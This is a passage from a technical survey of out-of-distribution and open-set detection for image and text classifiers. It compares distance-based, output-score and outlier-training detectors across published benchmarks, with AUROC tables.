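Adding a class also takes little computation. Once someone has labelled 30 mackerel, the system averages their feature vectors and adds the mean to its list, with no further training. In Bendale and Boult's experiments, learning W took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but adding each later class only required computing its mean. Under the nearest non-outlier rule, adding a class doesn't change the accepted regions of the old ones, whereas under OSNN it can shrink the regions of neighbouring classes.

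Mahalanobis distance needs one more step, because the new class also affects the shared covariance. Lee and colleagues update it as

S ← (C/(C + 1)) S + (1/(C + 1)) S_new

where C is the number of old classes and S_new is the covariance of the new class. This gives every added class equal weight regardless of size. On a boat with three known species, 30 mackerel would determine a quarter of the matrix, which is risky with hundreds of features.

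Mahalanobis distance still did well when Lee and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then added the other half. They measured accuracy on old and new classes while varying the balance between the two, and summarised the results as the area under a curve. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for both plain nearest class mean and a softmax layer retrained with a small stored set of old images.

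All these updates keep the network fixed, which limits both detection and learning. If the network's features for mackerel lie almost exactly on the haddock mean, every distance in this section ranks mackerel as familiar. Adding a mackerel mean later doesn't help much either, because the two means would nearly coincide and the classifier would do little better than chance at telling the species apart.

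## The features the detector is given

A detector's success depends on both its formula and the representation it receives. A network can only lose information about its input as it turns pixels into softmax probabilities, but what remains is often easier for a detector to use.

### From pixels to probabilities

Raw pixels keep everything the camera recorded, but the distances between them often reflect irrelevant changes. Suppose a photograph of a cod is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If slightly brighter lighting raises every value by 0.1, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. Changing every value in an 8 × 8 patch by 0.3, perhaps enough to replace the cod's fin with another species' fin, moves it by 0.3 × √192, or 4.2. A nearest-neighbour rule would then rank the brighter cod as more unfamiliar than the fish with the wrong fin.

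Early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers to patterns that help separate the classes. The last step, from penultimate features to logits, is linear, so it is easy to count the feature directions it discards. A network with 512 features and six classes computes six weighted sums, and moving the features along any of at least 506 independent directions leaves all six sums unchanged. Mahalanobis distance on the features can detect a new class that differs from the known classes only along those directions, but the maximum logit and MSP can't.

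| Representation | Keeps | Loses or obscures | Detectors it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | Everything recorded | Class differences, under changes of light or position | Distance rules, if the camera and scene are fixed |
| Early-layer features | Edges, colours, textures | Much of the object's identity | One-class SVM, for noise or another kind of image |
| Penultimate features | Patterns that separate the classes | Patterns that don't | Nearest neighbours, class means, Mahalanobis distance |
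| Logits | Total evidence for each class | Which features supplied it | Maximum logit, energy, OpenMax |
| Softmax vector | Relative evidence | The overall level of the logits | MSP and entropy, with mixed results for forests |

### Feature collapse

A classifier trained only to separate its classes may map a new class onto an old one. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using two measurements, ear shape and tail bushiness, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a species. Cats average 5 on ear shape and dogs average −5, while both average 0 on tail bushiness. Ear shape alone separates them almost perfectly, so keeping the tail measurement barely lowers the training loss.

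Suppose the network receives a fox, whose ears score 5, like a cat's, and whose very bushy tail scores 8. If the features include both measurements, the fox is 8 standard deviations from the cat mean and easy to flag. If they include only ear shape, the fox lies exactly on the cat mean, its nearest neighbours are cats, and its softmax confidence is close to 1. This is called feature collapse, in which different inputs get the same or nearly the same features.

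No detector applied afterwards can undo the collapse, because two inputs with identical features get identical scores. For whole groups, let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of cat and fox features. Whatever the detector and threshold,

share of foxes flagged − share of cats flagged ≤ ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz

If the two densities coincide, the right-hand side is zero, and the detector can catch more foxes only by flagging just as many more cats. An animal with ears halfway between the two species would still stand out, so collapse depends on which features the new class shares with the old ones.

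A classifier's features can be expected to lose some information about the input, since telling k classes apart takes only log₂ k bits, rounded up (Garrepalli, 2022, *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*). Ten classes need 4 bits, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image has 24,576. But networks usually keep far more than the minimum, so the loss has to be measured.

A poor detection result isn't enough to show feature collapse. In Shah's test on apple leaves, the MSP threshold that accepted 95% of leaves also accepted nearly all the flower photographs. This could have happened because the features no longer distinguished leaves from flowers, or because they did but the MSP score didn't reflect it.

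### The oracle analysis

Garrepalli's method distinguishes these two explanations by training an "oracle" detector on labelled examples of the unknown classes:

1. Train a network on 60% of the images from the known classes.
2. Compute its features for another 20% of the known images and an equal number of unknown ones, and train a random forest of 1,000 trees to separate the two groups.
3. Test the forest on the remaining 20% and an equal number of new images from the same unknown classes.

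If the oracle does well, the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and an ordinary detector that does badly is failing to use it. Garrepalli then repeats the test with oracle features, which come from a network that was also trained on the unknown classes.

The experiments used six known classes from CIFAR-10 and 80 from CIFAR-100. Some networks were trained with ordinary softmax, while "hybrid" networks were also trained to reconstruct the image from their features. The isolation forest method used one forest per class and took the lowest score, while LOF used all classes together. The table gives AUROCs. For the oracle, it gives the result of the better of two designs on each dataset.

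| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOF | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.441 | 0.413 |
| Isolation forest | 0.593 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.462 |
| MSP | 0.734 | 0.738 | 0.675 | 0.676 |
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Oracle detector | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| Oracle detector and features | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.822 | 0.857 |

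The hybrid CIFAR-10 network with the maximum logit falls 0.213 short of a perfect AUROC. The oracle detector recovers 0.196 of that and oracle features another 0.014, so nearly all the error comes from the detector. On CIFAR-100 the shortfall is 0.276. The detector accounts for 0.104 of it and the features for 0.029. The remaining 0.143 persists even when the network has trained on every class. Garrepalli concludes that research should focus on better scores, but that features also need to improve when there are many known classes.

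With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the features account for a larger share of the shortfall (0.082), though the detector still accounts for more (0.129). Hybrid training kept more information in the features and removed most of their part of the shortfall, but the maximum logit and the isolation forest couldn't use the extra information. The maximum logit gained only 0.011, and the isolation forest got worse.

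The oracle was trained on the classes it must detect, so 0.983 isn't a realistic target for a detector of unforeseen classes. The estimate may also be too low, because another classifier might find differences that the random forest missed. The networks were also weak, with accuracies of about 86% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100, so the exact split is mainly of historical interest.

Training with triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away, made the features more suitable for distance-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the isolation forest to 0.679 and that of LOF to 0.660. Features from one layer earlier in the same network gave only 0.428 and 0.462.

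Training a network only to reconstruct images did not produce features that worked on every dataset. With features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, isolation forests reached an AUROC of 0.99 for handwritten digits but only 0.52 for CIFAR-10. Even for the digits, the AUROC was 0.52 without a penalty that kept the features small.

### Early layers and channel averages

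If later layers discard differences, a detector can use an earlier layer. In 2019, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues fitted a one-class SVM to each layer of a classifier and chose the layer with the lowest detection error (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*). The best layer against all four OOD datasets they tried was the thirteenth residual layer for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and the ninth for the same design trained on CIFAR-100.

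A convolutional layer outputs a grid of values for each of its channels, often thousands of numbers in total. Because one-class SVMs work better with fewer, Abdelzad and colleagues averaged each channel:

q_k = (1/(wh)) Σ_i Σ_j |f_ijk|

where f_ijk is the value of channel k at position (i, j) of a w × h grid. A layer with 32 channels of 16 × 16 values then gives 32 numbers instead of 8,192. The average records how strongly a pattern appears in the picture but not where, so a fish with its fin in the wrong place could pass.

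The SVM had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for MSP and 0.88 for ODIN, when tested on the CIFAR-100 residual network with small ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images. It also detected all the random noise. But the unfamiliar images came from other collections, several of which had been shrunk to fit the network, and early layers may respond to traces of that processing. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can detect a different kind of image, but weaker evidence that it can detect a new species photographed with the same camera. Abdelzad and colleagues also needed an OOD dataset to choose the layer, although they trained the SVM only on familiar images.

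### Pretrained encoders

An encoder pretrained on a large, varied collection is less likely to discard information about the fox's tail, because its training involved many more distinctions than telling cats from dogs. The designer keeps the encoder fixed and fits a detector to its output vectors, called embeddings.

Two studies of product defects show how much the encoder can matter. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports that the performance of Dinomaly2, a trained neural detector, correlates strongly (R² = 0.91) with how accurately a linear classifier can label ImageNet photographs from the encoder's features. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares seven encoders using another trained detector and a single reference image. DINOv3, trained on images alone, did best, while CLIP, trained to match images with text, was much worse at locating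 defects.

Pasarkar and Dieng directly compare classical detectors on image encoders (ResNet18 and a vision transformer, ViT) and text encoders (BERT and RoBERTa). Their GMD method is the closest of their methods to a class-mean rule, because it fits a mixture of Gaussians and uses the Mahalanobis distance to the most likely one. The table shows their AUROCs for each encoder, averaged over five groups of datasets.

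| Encoder | Isolation forest | Nearest neighbours | LOF | GMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| ViT | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

On CIFAR-10, switching from ResNet18 to ViT raised the isolation forest's score from 0.63 to 0.88, a bigger gain than keeping ResNet18 and switching to any of the other three detectors. But on corrupted digits and house numbers, all four detectors did worse with ViT. Both image encoders were trained on ImageNet, but ViT's advantage on everyday objects apparently didn't extend to digits.

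In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired eight text encoders with eight detectors and found that some anomalies were hard to detect with any of the encoders. AUROC seldom exceeded 0.6 on hate speech or offensive language, where the embeddings scattered such posts among ordinary ones. Email spam was much easier to detect. A small encoder, MiniLM, reached 0.963 on spam with a one-class SVM, nearly matching the best result from a large OpenAI encoder, 0.964.

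An embedding can also fail to show a difference that a language model can detect in the text. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) treated positive film reviews as familiar and negative ones as anomalies. On one review dataset, a nearest-neighbour rule on embeddings from Mistral, a language model, had an AUROC of 0.54. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral that received 100 familiar reviews and rated new ones directly reached 0.82. Across all 12 datasets, however, the neighbour rule did better, with 0.79 against 0.56 for direct rating. Xiao and Fan suggest that a change of sentiment often doesn't clearly separate embeddings.

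### Reducing dimensions before detection

Reducing the number of features helps if it removes noise but keeps the unusual feature. For the fish that lies five standard deviations out on one of 1,000 features, the detector's AUROC was about 0.65. Keeping 50 features, including the unusual one, raises it to about 0.95. But a random choice of 50 includes that feature only 5% of the time. The AUROC is 0.5 the rest of the time, so the average is about 0.52, which is worse than using all 1,000 features.

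PCA keeps the high-variance directions instead of choosing directions at random. This would have suited Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, where unfamiliar images stood out only along such directions. It would make the fox harder to detect if familiar tails hardly varied. A detector can instead use the reconstruction error as its score, which measures the part of an input that PCA discards. In Xiao and Fan's tests, that score had an average AUROC of 0.72 across all embeddings and datasets, compared with 0.78 for nearest neighbours on the full embeddings.

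A learned reduction didn't help on average either. DPAD trains a network to pack familiar data densely into fewer dimensions, then applies a nearest-neighbour score. It averaged 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the plain nearest-neighbour rule, though it did better on the Enron emails (0.87 against 0.79). Having many dimensions wasn't a problem in itself, since 4,096-number embeddings from large language models generally worked better than the 300-number vectors of GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

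Text encoders compute a vector for every word or word fragment, and these must first be reduced to one vector for the whole text. Xiao and Fan found that the vector at the end-of-text marker usually worked better than the average of all the vectors. For one version of Mistral, the mean AUROC over 10 detectors and 12 datasets was 0.76 with the end vector and 0.69 with the average.

### The gap between detectors

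Better encoders raise many scores, but they don't reliably bring the detectors closer together. Xiao and Fan's AUROCs, averaged over the 12 datasets, show two different patterns:

| Detector | GloVe | BERT | Average of 33 embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation forest | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| One-class SVM | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
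| LOF | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The scores of the one-class SVM, nearest neighbours and LOF differ by about 0.1 on BERT but by less than 0.04 when averaged over all 33 embeddings, 30 of which come from newer models. The isolation forest scores about 0.10 or more below the best detector in every column. The last column is too optimistic for all four detectors, because it uses the embedding that gave each one its best test result. Averaging over 33 embeddings can also hide large differences on individual ones. The language models that produce the embeddings all date from before 2025, so newer encoders might give different results.

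In Pasarkar and Dieng's results, the gap between the best and worst of the four detectors grew from 0.11 with ResNet18 to 0.20 with ViT on images, and from 0.06 with BERT to 0.08 with RoBERTa on text. LOF caused the growth on images. Without it, the gap there shrank from 0.07 to 0.04. The detectors' training data already contained the anomalies, so an encoder that groups similar anomalies together can make each one look normal relative to its neighbours.

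Cao and colleagues' results on text-message spam show the same danger for the neighbour rule. About 3% of the messages were spam, and the detectors again trained on spam and legitimate messages together. With OpenAI's smaller third-generation encoder, the isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.62, the one-class SVM 0.58 and nearest neighbours 0.23. Cao and colleagues observed that spam formed compact clusters, so a spam message probably had closer neighbours than an ordinary one. When Xiao and Fan trained the neighbour rule on legitimate messages alone, its AUROC averaged 0.75 on the same spam collection.

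## Comparisons on image classifiers

A fair comparison uses the same trained network for every detector, because better features can raise all the scores. In 2019, Roady and colleagues compared six detectors this way on two large collections of high-resolution photographs, when most tests used tiny pictures and at most 100 classes. Much stronger networks have since replaced theirs, but the experiment still illustrates how much the ranking of detectors can depend on the classifier.

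### Softmax wins on ImageNet and loses on Places

They trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a second copy on 217 of the 434 classes in Places, a collection of scenes. The first network labelled 78% of familiar images correctly and the second 55%. Each network was tested on detecting Gaussian noise, images from the other collection, and images from the held-out classes of its own collection. The noise is far-OOD and the held-out classes are near-OOD, with the other collection in between. Every test used 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column is the plain average of the other six.

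| Score | ImageNet network: noise | Places images | Held-out classes | Places network: noise | ImageNet images | Held-out classes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.604 | 0.589 | 0.756 |
| ODIN | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.889 | 0.499 | 0.474 | 0.770 |
| OpenMax | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.625 | 0.800 |
| One-class SVM | 0.985 | 0.828 | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.759 |
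| Mahalanobis | 0.886 | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.693 | 0.714 | 0.762 |

MSP, the one-class SVM and Mahalanobis distance have almost equal average AUROCs, but their ranking differs between datasets. On the held-out ImageNet classes, MSP beat the SVM by 0.089 and Mahalanobis distance by 0.096. On the held-out Places classes, it came last of the three, 0.125 behind Mahalanobis distance. With samples this large, an AUROC near 0.8 has a sampling error of only about 0.003, so the choice of test images can't explain these differences. A sixth detector, which sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, stayed within 0.002 of MSP in every test.

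Roady and colleagues link the output scores' poor results on Places to the network's low accuracy. As on Cars196, low confidence is a poor sign of novelty when the classifier is unsure about many familiar images. On the Places network, MSP reached an AUROC of only 0.758 even when the unfamiliar inputs were noise. Ambiguous scenes affect Mahalanobis distance less.

Two networks aren't enough to prove this, since they also differ in subject and number of classes. A further experiment varied the size of the ImageNet network, from 10 to 152 layers and from 16 to 128 channels per layer, and detection improved as accuracy rose. This supports the link within one dataset but doesn't show whether Mahalanobis distance would outperform MSP on a deliberately weak ImageNet network.

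ODIN performed best in all three ImageNet tests, but for the Places network it was slightly worse than chance on both sets of real photographs. This may be because Roady and colleagues tuned every detector on Gaussian noise. On Places, ODIN beat MSP by 0.131 on noise but trailed it by more than 0.1 on photographs. Settings that suit one kind of outlier can evidently hurt performance on another, and the two noise columns overstate how well any detector with tunable settings performs.

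*Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, has simpler results because it leaves out the network trained on Places. It reports a measure that counts a familiar image only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly, so the score can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. On the held-out ImageNet classes, ODIN scored 0.714, MSP 0.688 and Mahalanobis distance 0.502. Someone who read only this version would conclude that Mahalanobis distance is a poor choice, although it gave the best result on the held-out Places classes a year earlier.

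The 2020 version explains ODIN's success better. Temperature scaling alone produced much of the gain with almost no overhead, while the full method needed more than three times as much memory as MSP. The best temperature for detection differed from the one that made the probabilities most trustworthy. All the detectors became less accurate as the features of the unfamiliar images got closer to those of the familiar ones, but ODIN kept roughly the same lead.

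### Training with background images

Roady and colleagues also trained networks with a set of background images, which stand in for all unfamiliar inputs. The loss trains the network to give all classes equal probability on these images and to keep their feature vectors short. In the 2019 experiment, the background images came from Places for the ImageNet network and from ImageNet for the Places network. The table gives AUROCs first for ordinary training, then for training with background images.

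| Score | ImageNet network: Places images | Held-out classes | Places network: ImageNet images | Held-out classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.823 → 0.910 | 0.785 → 0.795 | 0.604 → 0.860 | 0.589 → 0.600 |
| ODIN | 0.906 → 0.957 | 0.852 → 0.856 | 0.499 → 0.912 | 0.474 → 0.643 |
| OpenMax | 0.792 → 0.837 | 0.741 → 0.761 | 0.797 → 0.855 | 0.625 → 0.597 |
| One-class SVM | 0.828 → 0.944 | 0.696 → 0.737 | 0.624 → 0.901 | 0.617 → 0.655 |
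| Mahalanobis | 0.592 → 0.403 | 0.689 → 0.608 | 0.693 → 0.485 | 0.714 → 0.660 |

The three simple scores are no longer nearly tied. Averaged over all six tests, including noise, the one-class SVM reaches 0.865, MSP 0.844 and Mahalanobis distance 0.641.

The biggest gains are in the two columns where the background and test images came from the same collection. An ImageNet network trained with Places images should reject other Places images more easily. On the held-out classes, MSP gained only about 0.01. Roady and colleagues removed the overlap between collections in 2020 by training with indoor scenes and testing on outdoor ones. Background images still helped modestly on their stricter measure, raising MSP from 0.713 to 0.746 for outdoor scenes and from 0.688 to 0.717 for held-out ImageNet classes.

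Short feature vectors may explain why Mahalanobis distance gets worse when the one-class SVM gets better on the same features, though nobody tested this in the experiment. Suppose that familiar images of one class have a standard deviation of 1 on 12 features and 0.1 on another 500, and that the class mean is 10 on one of the 12 and zero everywhere else. The squared distance of a familiar image from the mean then averages 17 (12 + 5) by Euclidean distance and 512 by Mahalanobis distance. A background image that the network maps to a vector of zeros scores 100 on both. It stands out by Euclidean distance, which the SVM's Gaussian kernel uses, but by Mahalanobis distance it looks more familiar than any real member of the class. Real features are less extreme, but the same effect would push the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance below 0.5.

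Replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class requires no background images, but it gave mixed results. When Roady and colleagues made this change, the AUROC of the top output on held-out classes fell from 0.785 to 0.698 on ImageNet and rose from 0.589 to 0.639 on Places. The same change helped a great deal in Shah's test on apple leaves, where softmax was a weak detector, as it was on Places.

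### Outlier examples on apple leaves

In that 2026 test, Shah compared several ways of training with outliers. The outliers were 1,600 photographs of objects from outside the ImageNet classes, chosen because ImageNet classifiers tend to label them confidently. Outlier exposure, one of the methods, adds a penalty on each outlier x′ to the usual classification loss:

penalty = −(λ/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′)

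where C is the number of classes and λ sets the strength. With five classes and λ = 1, the penalty has its minimum of 1.61 when all the probabilities are equal. It is 3.69 if one class gets 0.96 and the others 0.01 each. The network thus learns to be unsure about outliers, and MSP remains the score.

Energy fine-tuning works on the level of the logits instead. For a familiar image x and an outlier x′, it adds

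max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

which penalises familiar images with energy above m_in and outliers with energy below m_out. Shah set the two margins to the median energies of familiar images and outliers in the original network. A method called WOODS needs no labels on the outliers. It trains on a mixture of unmarked leaves and outliers, and tries to reject as much of the mixture as it can while limiting both false alarms on known leaves and classification errors. The simplest method adds an "unfamiliar" class to the classifier and trains it on the outliers.

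| Training | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers | FPR95, cars | Accuracy on leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outliers, MSP | 0.415 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| WOODS | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.916 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.551 | 0.936 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.212 | 0.306 | 0.923 |
| Extra class | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.944 |

Every method improved on plain MSP. But at the usual threshold, outlier exposure accepted 85% of the flowers as familiar, despite its AUROC of 0.826, while energy fine-tuning accepted 21%.

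The near-perfect result of the extra class should be read cautiously, because all the familiar images show apple leaves and the outliers show almost anything else. The network can therefore succeed by telling leaves from other objects. That is enough to reject flowers, cars and textures, but it would not detect a new disease on an apple leaf. Shah removed several rarer leaf conditions from the original collection before training. Holding them out as unknown classes would have made a much harder near-OOD test.

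### OD-test

Detectors trained with an "unfamiliar" class can do far worse when the training outliers are less varied. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) trained a network to separate one familiar dataset from one outlier dataset. The network was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% on average on a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

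They built this change of outliers into a procedure called OD-test:

1. Train the classifier or detector on a familiar dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Use one outlier dataset to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. Measure accuracy on equal numbers of familiar images and outliers from a different dataset.
4. Repeat with every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

The datasets ranged from greyscale digits with 784 pixels to colour photographs with 27,648 values, and each method was tested on 308 combinations. ODIN was the best method on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. A nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels matched or beat the other methods on the small greyscale pictures but was close to chance on the large photographs. Its overall average was still higher than that of a threshold on MSP or an ensemble of five networks. Measuring the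 neighbour distances on an autoencoder's compressed codes instead of raw pixels made the results worse.

OD-test gives a better idea of how tuned detectors handle outliers unlike those used for tuning, but its results look worse partly because of how the threshold is chosen. Suppose familiar images score between 0 and 1 and the first outlier set scores between 5 and 6. Any threshold from 1 to 5 separates them perfectly, so the designer picks 3. If the second outlier set scores evenly between 2 and 4, the detector accepts half of it, and its accuracy is 75%. The AUROC would still be 1, and a threshold set from familiar data alone, at about 0.95, would have caught every outlier. All the detectors in the experiment used the first outlier set for tuning, so the results can't show how well thresholds from familiar data would have worked.

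Shafaei and colleagues also conclude that more accurate classifiers weren't better detectors on average. Several scores worked better on VGG-16, an older network design, than on the more accurate ResNet-50. This seems to contradict the experiments with larger and smaller ResNets, although Vaze and colleagues also found that accuracy and detection were less closely linked across different designs than within one family. However, Shafaei and colleagues list accuracies on the training data. On a set of 200 classes, ResNet-50 had 90% and VGG-16 had 70%, and some of that gap may be memorisation.

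### Four scores on the same layers

Neither of these studies puts an isolation forest, a one-class SVM and a nearest-neighbour rule on the same neural features. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did so, with MSP as the baseline. Their own detector is a nearest-neighbour rule that combines M layers:

T(x) = (1/M) Σ_i r_i(x) / Q_i

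Here r_i(x) is the distance from the input to its nearest training example in layer i, and Q_i is the average of that distance for familiar data. Dividing by Q_i stops a layer with large values from dominating. The SVM and the forest used the same layers and the same kind of averaging.

Label smoothing changes the training targets. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is 0.01 instead of 0. Earlier work had found that this pulls the features of each class into a tighter cluster. If a familiar image's nearest-neighbour distance shrinks from 2 to 1 while an unfamiliar image's shrinks from 4 to 3, the ratio of the unfamiliar distance to the familiar one rises from 2 to 3. Bahri and colleagues prove that the ratio grows under this kind of contraction, but they assume the contraction and don't derive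 it from the training loss.

The table shows their AUROCs for each training set, averaged over the unfamiliar sets. SVHN contains house numbers, and the CelebA network learned to recognise smiling faces.

| Training data | Unfamiliar sets | MSP | Nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour, smoothed | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
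| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| SVHN | 7 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CelebA | 7 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| All | 31 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The neighbour rule has the best average on every training set with smoothing, and on all but SVHN without it. The SVM used the same layers, so its lower figures are probably due to its formula rather than missing information.

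The forest's figures are suspicious. Its AUROC was below 0.5 in 20 of the 31 tests, and was 0.064 for handwritten characters against CIFAR-10, which means it ranked the two groups almost perfectly in reverse. In each of the seven CIFAR-10 tests, the forest's AUROC and the SVM's add up to between 1.00 and 1.04. Against house numbers, for example, they were 0.677 and 0.323. This pattern would appear if the forest ranked inputs much as the SVM did but its scores had the wrong sign, and software libraries differ on which sign means "anomalous". Reversing all 31 results would raise the forest's average to 0.59, about level with the SVM and still well behind the neighbour rule.

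The averages also mix near-OOD and far-OOD tests, and on CIFAR-10 the ranking of the methods depends on the kind of test. On the similar pictures of CIFAR-100, a near-OOD test, MSP had an AUROC of 0.63 and the smoothed neighbour rule 0.60. On handwritten characters, a far-OOD test, MSP had 0.36 and the neighbour rule 0.96. House numbers are an exception among the far-OOD sets, with 0.73 for MSP and 0.38 for the neighbour rule.

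Ten of the 31 tests used flipped copies of the familiar images, which not everyone would call unfamiliar, since a mirrored photograph of a car is still an ordinary one. All the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on mirrored CIFAR-10 images. The networks were also small, even for 2021. For the colour datasets, Bahri and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s, for ten passes through the data.

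### Output scores against embeddings

On stronger networks, the best scores are much closer together. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, used ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Their neighbour score is the average cosine distance to the ten nearest training images. They tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the reverse, and four pairs of greyscale datasets of digits, clothing and Roman numerals. The table shows the average AUROC for each group.

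| Score | Swin: CIFAR | Swin: greyscale | ResNet-50: CIFAR | ResNet-50: greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.857 | 0.895 |
| Entropy | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.866 | 0.910 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.998 | 0.784 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.883 | 0.997 |
| Isolation forest | 0.758 | 0.926 | 0.625 | 0.816 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.974 | 0.997 | 0.872 | 0.986 |

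Kuan and Mueller recommend the neighbour score, which was best or close to best in all four columns. Both work for Cleanlab, which distributes the score in its software, but they have published the code for their experiments. The score's advantage depends heavily on the pair of datasets. On the greyscale sets, where the images look plainly different, the neighbour score and Mahalanobis distance are nearly perfect and the output scores aren't. On the CIFAR pairs, which are closer to a real near-OOD problem, the neighbour score beats entropy by only 0.012 with Swin and 0.006 with ResNet-50.

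The performance of Mahalanobis distance varies most with the kind of test. With ResNet-50, it is the best score on greyscale images but second to last on the CIFAR pairs. The relative version corrects most of the weakness on the CIFAR pairs, as it did for Ren and colleagues. But with Swin, the relative version scored only 0.875 when the network was trained on Roman numerals and the unfamiliar images were digits, while the plain distance scored 0.995.

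Entropy beat MSP in all 12 comparisons. The difference was usually below 0.025, though it was 0.049 in one comparison, so entropy seems a safe replacement for MSP on these networks but not an important improvement.

The isolation forest was last in every column. Its AUROC on Swin features was 0.92 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and 0.59 with CIFAR-100. The small number of images per class in each tree may explain some of the drop, as with Diers and Pigorsch's forest on CIFAR-100.

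Changing the network can matter more than changing the score. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, MSP had an AUROC of 0.63 on the small network of Bahri and colleagues, 0.93 on ResNet-50 and 0.97 on Swin. On this pair, plain MSP on Swin beat every score that Kuan and Mueller tried on ResNet-50.

### Combining scores

MSP and distance scores fail on different inputs, so a combination might catch what each misses, but the simplest attempts haven't achieved much. Kuan and Mueller appended each image's class probabilities to its embedding and searched for neighbours using the longer vector. The AUROC never changed by more than about 0.001. They point out that the probabilities add no new information because they are computed from the embedding. Scale may also matter, since the embeddings have 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, while a vector of probabilities has a Euclidean length of at most 1 and hardly affects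 the distance unless given more weight.

Averaging over layers can even do harm. On the CelebA network with label smoothing, Bahri and colleagues list the neighbour rule's results for single layers as well as for the average of all four:

| Unfamiliar set | Logits | Penultimate layer | One layer earlier | Two layers earlier | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
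| Small ImageNet images | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The average is worse than the best single layer in each row because the weak layers add noise, but it protects against choosing a very bad layer. For example, the earliest layer detects handwritten characters best but does little better than chance on the photographs. Choosing the best layer for each row would require examples of the unfamiliar images.

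A more careful combination is ViM (virtual-logit matching). It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, as PCA does, and measures the length of the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside them. It multiplies that length by a constant to get an extra logit for "unfamiliar", then applies softmax to all the logits. The resulting probability of "unfamiliar" is the score. For a fish with logits of 9, 3 and 0, an extra logit of 5 gives a score of 0.02 and an extra logit of 10 gives 0.73. The score rises if the features are unusual or if the evidence for every known class is weak.

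### Plankton in Daya Bay

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) tested 22 detectors on marine images, using the software and protocol of *OpenOOD*, version 1.5. They report that ViM significantly outperformed the other methods, especially on far-OOD images. Those methods included the energy score, which uses only logits, and Residual, which uses only the part of the features outside the main directions. ViM combines both kinds of information, and this worked better than using either alone, at least on these data.

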